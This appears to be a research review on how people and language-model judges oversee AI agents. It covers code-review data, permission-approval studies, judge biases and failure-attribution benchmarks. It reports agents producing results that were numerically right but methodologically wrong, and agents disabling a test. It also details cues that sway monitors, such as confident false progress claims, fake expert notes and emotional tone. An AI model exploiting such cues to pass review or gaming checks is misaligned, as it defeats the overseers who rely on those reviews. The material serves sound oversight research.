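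In the Magentic-UI studies, a sensible process led people to accept wrong answers, but people can also accept a bad process because the answer is right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes such a case from a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary lab work.

In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. It had to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the allowed margin and passed. The team discovered this "numerically right but methodologically wrong" result only when they reviewed how the agent had done the analysis.

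The automatic check measured something real, the final number, but that number couldn't show whether the method would work on another set of flies. The result wasn't especially polished, and more persuasive or plainer writing from the agent wouldn't have affected the check.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. To check quickly whether the analysis was on track, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But he also described an error that this kind of plot can hide. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the curves still rise and fall in the right places.

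That plot is good evidence against large errors, so an expert who accepts it isn't being careless or falling for style. It is poor evidence against a shift of one frame, however. The plot becomes misleading only if a reviewer thinks that because it looks right, it rules out both kinds of error.

Passi and Singh studied people whose job was to examine agents closely, and they didn't count how often errors went unnoticed. Ordinary users are likely to look less carefully, partly because there is so much text to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

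### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software companies usually have one developer review another's changes before adding them to the product. When an agent wrote the change, the reviewer typically sees the finished change and a description of it, not the agent's whole transcript. Company records still show how reviewers cope when the amount to review grows quickly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold,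 so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found no problems, so a silent approval doesn't prove that they skimmed. The share of changes no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which is a clearer sign of skipping. Some of that rise came from company policy, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

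He et al. compared AI-written code changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance or closure. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers let AI-written code through more easily because it looks professional. It is weak because the two kinds of change may differ in difficulty and the company decided which ones to label.

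Despite the thinner review, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. It fell slightly. This is reassuring about sudden disasters, but reversions are an imperfect measure of how well people review:

- Developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault and would rather undo the change than repair it. If people read less code, they may also notice fewer faults.
- A growing number of changes dilutes the share. The number of reversions per developer did rise, by a factor of about 1.4, while changes of all kinds rose by a factor of about 1.8.
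- Some faults take longer to show. Code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later, and developers may never reverse it.
- The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, in which case a steady rate says little about the human reviewers.

He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was added to a code repository, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix there than a new feature. They call this link coarse because they couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

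Reviewers outside this company are also paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

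Much of this could be arithmetic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each change, that growth alone would cut comments per line by more than 40%. But if larger changes contain more faults, reviewers should be writing more comments on them. The decline was also similar whether or not a change showed signs of AI use, which suggests that volume matters more than anything distinctive about AI's style. (Some changes in the first group probably did involve AI, since developers don't always leave a trace of it.)

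Accounts that submitted at least 300 accepted changes in a quarter received the least scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues found that, at the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, compared with about half in early 2024. Among projects that stayed active throughout, the figure was nearer 40%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most changes people made with AI's help closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved these changes faster and scrutinized them less when they came from people with little or no ownership of the code than when they came from core members. For changes made without AI, the pattern was reversed. Perhaps AI makes a newcomer's code look like an insider's, in which case reviewers would be relying on surface impressions. But newcomers using AI may also take on simpler tasks, and the paper leaves the types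 of task for future research.

### Approving an agent's actions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. Plans come up less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted, and users may reject them over matters of taste as well as mistakes. A single command is usually harmless and is hard to judge without its context.

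To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence that people become worse overseers as an agent's session gets longer, but it isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. They were also working in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing human approval with an automatic approver.

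The study doesn't give the share of ordinary commands that testers rejected, which is needed to calculate J. If they rejected 3%, the same share as Claude Code's users, J would have been about 0.14 early on and 0.02 after 50 requests, when testers would barely have distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

Habit, fading attention and the rarity of dangerous commands explain the decline better than the polish of the agent's writing does. Polish is an unlikely cause because the experimenters swapped in a visibly dangerous command without changing how persuasively the agent wrote.

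Many users have stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

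Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. However, an agent that doesn't stop for approval does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. An interruption also shows only that the user saw one problem, not how many others they missed.

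Oversight of individual actions becomes rarer as tasks get harder. Among actions that other companies' agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% had some human involvement on very simple tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and some companies may have people review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Still, the figures suggest that people are less involved in individual steps on the tasks where a flaw would be hardest to find afterwards.

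### Skipping the record or being swayed by it

A person who approves an agent's work without reading the record can't have been swayed by the record's tone. Company data mostly show whether people approved, commented or intervened, so they are better evidence of skipped reviews than of misplaced trust.

The third Magentic-UI study offers a rough way to tell the two apart, because it recorded how long people took. With the ordinary trace, participants spent an average of 252 seconds on wrong answers they accepted and 271 seconds on those they caught. With the new interface, the averages were 234 and 230 seconds. Most of the people who missed errors evidently did more than glance at the answer.

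Participants missed errors partly because they often spent their time checking things that have a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, when the error was somewhere else. These checks tested the substance of the agent's work, but only the part that was easy to verify. A reviewer who has confirmed the sums may feel justified in trusting the rest, even if the agent started with the wrong ticket price.

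People can also skip the trace but still read the agent's account of it, as the four participants who concentrated on the final result did. In the billing example, such a reviewer would see little besides the closing message. Its wording could then strongly affect the reviewer's judgment, because they would have nothing to check it against.

Skipping can therefore increase or decrease the weight of surface cues. If longer transcripts lead people to read only the closing message, polish in that message may sway them more, and b5 would be above zero even though they are no more easily impressed than before. If longer transcripts lead people to approve work without reading anything, polish has no effect, so b5 would be below zero while false acceptance reaches 100%. Rewriting the agent's messages in a plainer style might help the first group of reviewers but would do nothing for the second.

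## Language models as judges of tone, length and plausibility

Researchers can show a language model the same piece of work twice with a single feature changed, and the first judgment won't affect the second. The influence of that feature is therefore much easier to measure in model judges than in people. Most of the tests use short answers, so they don't measure how accurate model judges are on long agent transcripts.

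### Prompting a judge and measuring what sways it

In the most common set-up, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider things like accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail, and ignore the answers' length and order. The model writes a short explanation and ends with its verdict, A or B. Other judges see a single answer and decide whether it is correct.

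To measure the effect of a cue, the researchers add it to one answer, change nothing else and ask again. But a judge may also change its verdict when it gets exactly the same prompt twice, so they repeat the original prompt as well and subtract:

excess = (share of verdicts that change with the cue) − (share that change on repetition)

If 26 of 100 verdicts change with the cue and 10 change on repetition, the excess is 16. The cue's real effect is probably a little larger, because random variation sometimes reverses a change the cue caused.

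Earlier tests usually padded the worse answer. This can reveal a judge that likes padding, which makes extra mistakes only in that case. A judge that dislikes padding makes extra mistakes only when the better answer is padded, so it looked unbiased in those tests.

### From rewarding padding to punishing it

The idea that model judges favor long answers dates from the first systematic tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this verbosity bias and tested for it by padding lists in 23 chatbot answers with repetition. Judges that correctly called two identical answers a tie could still rate a padded answer above the original. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) included verbosity in CALM, a set of tests for twelve judge biases.

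Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in their audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, that padding sways more capable judges less but still affects them. They added the same harmless filler to answers from a benchmark designed to mislead judges. The verbosity effect was 0.547 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Without any filler, the small model picked the better answer only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It may have been easy to sway because it could not reliably tell which answer was better. Taking the majority verdict from five runs barely helped (48%) because the model kept making the same mistakes.

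Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They are much cheaper to run, so developers may be tempted to use them for far more judging. The table shows how often each kind of judge picked the better answer, using medians for the groups.

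| Cue and judge | No cue | Cue on worse answer | Cue on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding: GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Padding: 2026 language models | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Padding: typed decision models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Fake citation: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| Fake citation: GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| Fake citation: 2026 language models | 67% | 89% | 31% |
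| Fake citation: typed decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with padding or fake citations. The 2026 models mark both down, so these cues still affect their verdicts. When the better answer carried a fake citation, the excess was 7 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 26 and 35 for the 2026 models. The effect of swapping the order of the answers has fallen from 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o to at most 6 for the 2026 models.

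Penalizing padding or citations isn't necessarily a mistake. In the padding test, both answers reached the right conclusion and the "better" one was only clearer, so padding it may have made it the worse of the two. The citations were invented, and some were absurd, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. A careful person might also trust an answer less after reading that. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges are wrong to penalize them.

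Whether judges prefer longer or shorter answers also depends on the model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was neutral. All of them preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off, so they could recognise when extra length was useful. A newer Gemini model in the October 2026 comparison marked down padded answers, which suggests that developers can't assume a preference will carry over to the next version. Judges that look at images may still be easier to sway. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that they were swayed more by verbosity than by the order of the answers.

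### Tone, confidence and claimed authority

Emotional tone had the largest effect in the October 2026 comparison. When the researchers replaced the better answer with a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful rewrite, the 2026 language models picked it 30% of the time, down from 97%. For the typed decision models, the rate fell from 99% to 42%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same ways made almost no difference.

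One angry rewrite of a correct sum began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The arithmetic was still right, but a judge asked to consider helpfulness could reasonably mark it down. Some rewrites reversed the verdicts of nearly all the language models, while others reversed almost none, so the rewrites that reversed more verdicts may have changed more than the tone.

Agents' reports are more often confident than angry or sad. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, cite a study in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty. Human readers similarly trusted an AI's answers less when they opened with "I am not sure". *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's commentary, and not its actions, can sway model judges, and that false claims of progress sway them more than tone does.

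Claims about what other people think affect the typed decision models more than current language models. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence saying that most people preferred the worse answer. The sentence changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two typed decision models built on it. The typed models were trained differently and don't write an explanation, and the study can't show which of these differences matters.

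### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge's explanation may not reveal such effects. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this in *The Silent Judge* by labelling answers with a date or a source. When the first of two answers to a factual question was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 42% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ever mentioned the dates in its explanations. GPT-4o instead justified its choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness.

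A larger study by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges with more kinds of label, and most explanations again left the labels out. On factual questions, however, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so mentioning a cue didn't stop it from having an effect.

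A judge can reasonably consider an answer's date, since a factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be outdated. The bigger problem for anyone overseeing the judge is that its explanation doesn't mention the date. If a judge approves the billing agent's work and praises its thorough testing, that praise is weak evidence that the testing led to the approval.

### Plausible explanations and leniency

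*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates a judge's threshold for accepting an answer from its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Fourteen models that can read images judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer and kept the image, question and answer fixed.

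| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.19 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.17 |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.17 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.17 |

Explanations made the judges accept more of everything. To check whether they also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

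- d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)
- c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the judge accepts more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. In the researchers' own judge-by-judge analysis, the threshold also moved clearly towards acceptance, and the average change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero.

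On average, the judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. They also accepted more right answers, so accuracy fell by less than two points and the effect is easy to miss in ordinary accuracy figures. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

The judges were swayed by a specific, coherent case for the answer, not by persuasive style or the mere presence of text. The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques, and the more rhetorical ones worked no better than the less rhetorical ones. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. A plausible explanation is therefore only partly a surface cue, because it makes claims that the judge could check against the image.

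Adding a visual mark to an explanation made judges even less likely to reject wrong answers. On a separate set of pictures, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the figure fell to 50.3%. The box only marked where the object was and did not show that the answer was right, much like the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study.

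Judges can also seem accurate because the cue they rely on usually favours the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that vision-language models used as judges favour the more informative of two answers. They were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was the wrong choice in half of them.

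*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges with and without access to the reasoning behind an answer. It concludes that fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges, while strong judges can make some use of it. The table, calculated from the paper's results on 500 factual questions, suggests a less favourable view of the strong judges.

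| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

Qwen3-8B became more lenient and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The two strong judges mostly became stricter. Claude gave the correct verdict more often overall (84%, up from 76%), but only because it rejected more answers in a set where more than three quarters were wrong. These answers came from a small model. When the reasoning came from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more wrong answers.

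Tu and colleagues also tested fluency separately by inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning. This made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer. False statements had a larger effect. The judges therefore responded to fluency as well as truth, although a reader might reasonably take irrelevant facts as a sign of muddled thinking.

### Judges that investigate and then defer

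An agent judge can run code, query a database or open files to check another agent's work, so it has less need to rely on impressions. Brown and colleagues tested whether someone else's statement could still sway such judges. Using four models and five sets of tasks, they told the judge that an expert had reviewed the work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the judge's own.

The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent because the expert had supposedly failed it.

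In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion in their own words and then deferred to the note (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7). The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking early or made up evidence. The exact shares are uncertain because a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7, sorted the reversals into these types.

Notes asserting that a fault was present had much more effect than notes asking the judge to look for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A note that named an expert but made no claim had about as much effect as meaningless filler. An agent's "Tests pass" is also a flat assertion, though it doesn't come from an outside expert. Notes had roughly half as much effect when they appeared partway through the transcript as when they were in the judge's instructions.

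Deferring to an expert is often reasonable. The note corrected 30% of the verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 had got wrong, sometimes by prompting the model to make a check it had skipped. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut the model's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones to 12%. Notes that falsely reported failure did more damage than notes that falsely reported success on four of the five task sets, so the judges weren't simply becoming lenient.

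In cases they had investigated for longer, the Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts and the open-weight judges reversed fewer. The experimenters didn't control how long the judges investigated, so the Claude result doesn't establish that more material makes a judge more suggestible. Claude may have spent longer on cases that were harder to settle, and an expert's opinion is more likely to change the verdict in those cases anyway.

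### Whether cues weigh more when the task is harder or the text longer

Several studies find that cues reverse more verdicts in close cases. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked judges which of two school texts was easier to understand, then asked again with the order swapped. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but only 66% of the closest ones. In the October 2026 comparison, most cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer were exceptions that reversed even confident verdicts.

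A cue with a constant weight would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that cue weight rises with difficulty. Suppose a cue always adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a judge picks an answer. It would raise a 45% chance to 57%, which changes the verdict, but it would raise a 20% chance only to 29%, which doesn't. The cue has equal weight in both cases, so b5 would be zero if difficulty replaced length in the equation for acceptance.

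Cai and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether persuasive explanations mislead judges more on harder questions. The judges answered 52% of the main questions correctly and 93% of a separate, easy set. Persuasive explanations raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by similar factors, about 1.7 on the main set and 1.6 on the easy one. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell more on the main set, by 12.5 percentage points compared with 7 on the easy set (from 84% to 77%). The comparison is limited because the two sets contained different questions and the wrong answers to the easy ones were deliberate.

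Studies in which models aren't acting as judges provide better evidence of a link with difficulty. In *BrokenMath* (2025), models accepted false premises more often on problems they couldn't solve. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested how readily models gave up their own answer to an economics question when a user disagreed. When the user claimed to be an expert, two of the models gave way more at every level of uncertainty. For GPT-5.4, the effect of claimed expertise instead grew with uncertainty, and a fourth model showed both patterns. The GPT-5.4 result is what the fallback claim predicts, but the model was defending its own answer rather than reviewing someone else's work.

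Marioriyad and colleagues expected labels to affect judges more on creative writing, which has no right answer to check. Source labels did affect GPT-4o more on stories than on factual questions, but date labels affected five of the six judges more on factual questions.

Even fewer studies test length. Lukassen and colleagues found that the relative length of the two answers made no difference to how often a cue reversed a typed decision model's verdict, but relative length doesn't measure how much the judge had to read. Tu and colleagues gave judges much more to read, but the extra text was the reasoning itself, so length and content changed together. Experiments that lengthen the material while keeping the cue fixed are hard to find, so it is largely untested whether polish sways a model judge more in a long transcript than in a short one.

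## Language models reviewing longer and harder agent trajectories

Researchers who test model reviewers on complete agent records mostly measure whether the reviewer can find an error, and they rarely vary how polished the agent's writing is. Their results are indirect evidence on whether reviewers fall back on surface impressions, because a reviewer that can't find errors has to base its verdict on something else.

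### Naming the step that caused a failure

The most common test is failure attribution, in which the reviewer reads the record of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. Many of these runs come from teams of agents, so the reviewer often names the responsible agent too. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two lists at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Step 16 caused the failure, because the second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which the retrieved table listed in tenth place.

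Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the cause more formally:

decisive step = the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal one would turn the failure into a success

Nobody reruns the agent with the better action. The reviewer has to work out from the record what would have happened.

In the billing example, the decisive step is when the agent wrote a faulty check for repeat charges, before it disabled the test. A reviewer who named the disabled test would get no credit in failure attribution, even though the disabled test is reason enough to reject the work. A reviewer with a low attribution score may therefore still be a useful overseer.

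The reviewer is also told from the start that the run failed, so it doesn't have to decide whether to accept or reject the run. These tests therefore can't measure leniency or J.

### Accuracy in short and long runs

Early results were poor. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to find the errors in 148 agent records. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that required both the type and the location of an error. Scores tended to be lower for longer records, with a correlation of −0.38 between length and accuracy in locating errors. Three of the models couldn't process the bug-fixing records because those averaged more than 600,000 tokens. These models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what model reviewers can do now.

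Newer reviewers are more accurate but still do worse on longer runs. Deng and colleagues tested their method, DeFA, on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Using the language model GLM-5.2, they found the exact step that caused the failure in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and in 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. These percentages fit 11 of 24 runs and 5 of 29, so the groups may have been small.

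Some of this fall comes from having more steps to choose from, which was also Russo's objection to the detergent experiment. Suppose a reviewer gives every step a suspicion score and picks the highest. The scores of sound steps follow a normal curve, and the faulty step's score follows the same curve shifted up by d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory. The chance of picking the faulty step out of n is then

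P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to the left of x. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.73 would be right about 46% of the time in a run of 20 steps and about 26% of the time in a run of 80. The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty steps from sound ones in both runs. If 20 and 80 steps are typical of the two groups, the number of steps could explain about two thirds of the fall that Deng and colleagues observed.

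*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Half of the runs continued for 48 steps or more after the decisive error. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step of that error with each of two methods. In the simpler one, the model read the whole record in a single prompt. In the other, called RCTA, it summarised the record in segments, retrieved the original text of suspicious steps and compared those steps with the instructions that agents had given each other.

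| Steps in the run | Number of runs | Whole record at once | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 23.6% |

When the model read each run all at once, its accuracy fell as runs got longer, to only 4 correct answers on the 212 longest. RCTA's accuracy fell by almost half between the first two groups and then stopped declining. The same model reviewed the same runs in both columns, so the effect of length depends heavily on how the reviewer reads the run.

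A stronger model also does better when reading the whole record at once. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17% this way, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With RCTA the two were much closer, at 30% and 27%.

Going through a record one step at a time did not help, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found only 5.3% of the decisive steps this way. A reviewer working this way stops at the first step that looks wrong, so an early false alarm ends the search. If the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it would get past nine sound steps without a false alarm 83% of the time, but past 99 only 14% of the time. It would therefore fail far more often when the error comes late, even if its accuracy on each step stayed the same.

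Xia and colleagues found no steady relation between length and accuracy on one part of Who&When. Their reviewer identified the exact step where the error occurred in 36% of the shortest runs, 30% and 40% of the two middle groups, and 45% of the longest. But these runs differed little in length. The shortest group had fewer than 2,000 tokens, and the longest group started at 2,900. In the other part of Who&When, the runs ranged from under 3,000 tokens to over 12,000. Judging by the reported percentages, the reviewer identified the exact step in three of the six shortest runs, one of the next six and none of the remaining twelve.

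That reviewer was small, with seven billion parameters, and each group contained at most about eleven runs. Even the longest runs it reviewed were probably short compared with the 500,000 tokens that coding agents now often produce. The result is consistent with the larger benchmarks, because a reviewer can do equally well on runs of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and still struggle with much longer ones.

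### Why long runs are not simply longer

In LongRCA Bench, comparing short runs with long ones can't isolate the effect of length, because the two groups contain largely different kinds of work. Web and service tasks averaged fewer than 60 steps, compared with 166 for travel planning and 287 for software repair. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating differences between the groups as an effect of length.

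RCTA found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 38% of the software-repair runs, its best result for any kind of task, although these runs were the longest on average. Reading the whole record at once found the step in only 2% of them. RCTA's relatively good score probably has more to do with the kind of error these runs contain than with their length. In a sample of 80 software-repair and terminal runs, 41 had their decisive error in an instruction that one agent passed to another, and RCTA looks these instructions up.

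Comparing runs within one kind of task removes some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues divided the travel-planning runs into three groups by the amount of text. A model reading everything at once found the exact step in 10.1% of the runs with the least text and 1.3% of those with the most, while RCTA's accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 17.5%. On the web tasks, neither method's accuracy declined steadily. Even within one kind of task, the long runs may come from harder problems, as they did for every agent in *Beyond Resolution Rates*.

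The reference answers are also uncertain. When two people independently annotated the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs of answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements. If people disagree more about longer runs, measured accuracy would fall with length even for a reviewer who read them all equally well. When Zhang and colleagues applied RCTA three times to the same 30 runs, any two attempts agreed on the step in only 50% to 57% of cases.

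Some apparent failures may be mistakes in counting. The usual prompt for reading a whole record at once, which Xia and colleagues reproduce, has the model count the messages itself, starting from zero. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 named the exact step in only 18% of the Who&When runs, but it came within one step in 47% and within three steps in 69%. DeFA's figures were 53%, 57% and 72%, so the two methods differ little for someone who only wants to know roughly where to look.

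Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, also found evidence that the prompt matters. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the part of Who&When whose runs average about 50 steps. With the plain prompt, it named the right step in 2 of 58 runs. With a prompt that guided its reasoning, it read the same complete records in a single pass and got 17 right. The model could evidently take in much more of these runs than it showed with the plain prompt.

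### Shortening the same record

A fairer test of length keeps the run fixed and changes how much text the reviewer sees. Luo and colleagues did this while testing the parts of their own method, CoLFA. One version of the record gave the full text of every step. Another included every step but replaced repeated passages with references, cut long passages and added a brief overview. These changes reduced token use by 37%. The reviewer could name any step in either version.

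On the LongRCA runs, the shorter version raised accuracy from 17.9% to 19.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 19.3% to 20.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. These gains, about 20 and 16 more correct answers out of 1,140, are small compared with the gaps between short and long runs. Length could still have a large effect, because cutting a record by a third is a much smaller change than going from 300 steps to 60. But the result gives some reason to doubt that the amount of text explains most of the decline.

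The complete CoLFA method, which reached 21.8% and 23.6%, also leaves out the detailed records of many steps and doesn't let the reviewer name those steps. The reviewer therefore has fewer answers to choose from as well as less text to read, so the extra improvement is weaker evidence about the effect of length.

Deng and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed how DeFA divides a record. DeFA normally shows the model one segment in full alongside summaries of the others. When the model instead received each record as a single segment, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%.

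More than half of that loss arose because the model overlooked the decisive step, and the rest because it misjudged the step after listing it as a possible cause. The step reached the final list of candidates in 75% of runs, down from 83%. When it did, the model chose it 59% of the time, down from 63%. But dividing the record also requires more model calls, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

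### Adding text and changing nothing else

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) isolates the effect of length more cleanly, but with tasks far simpler than reviewing an agent. Chroma builds search tools for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems for models, but its method is straightforward. The researchers put one sentence into a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered, such as "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" They then added more unrelated text without changing the sentence or the question.

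In tests of 18 models at eight text lengths, performance fell as the text grew, a decline now often called context rot. The decline was steeper when the sentence containing the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models handled these same questions well in short texts, so it was the added text that made them difficult.

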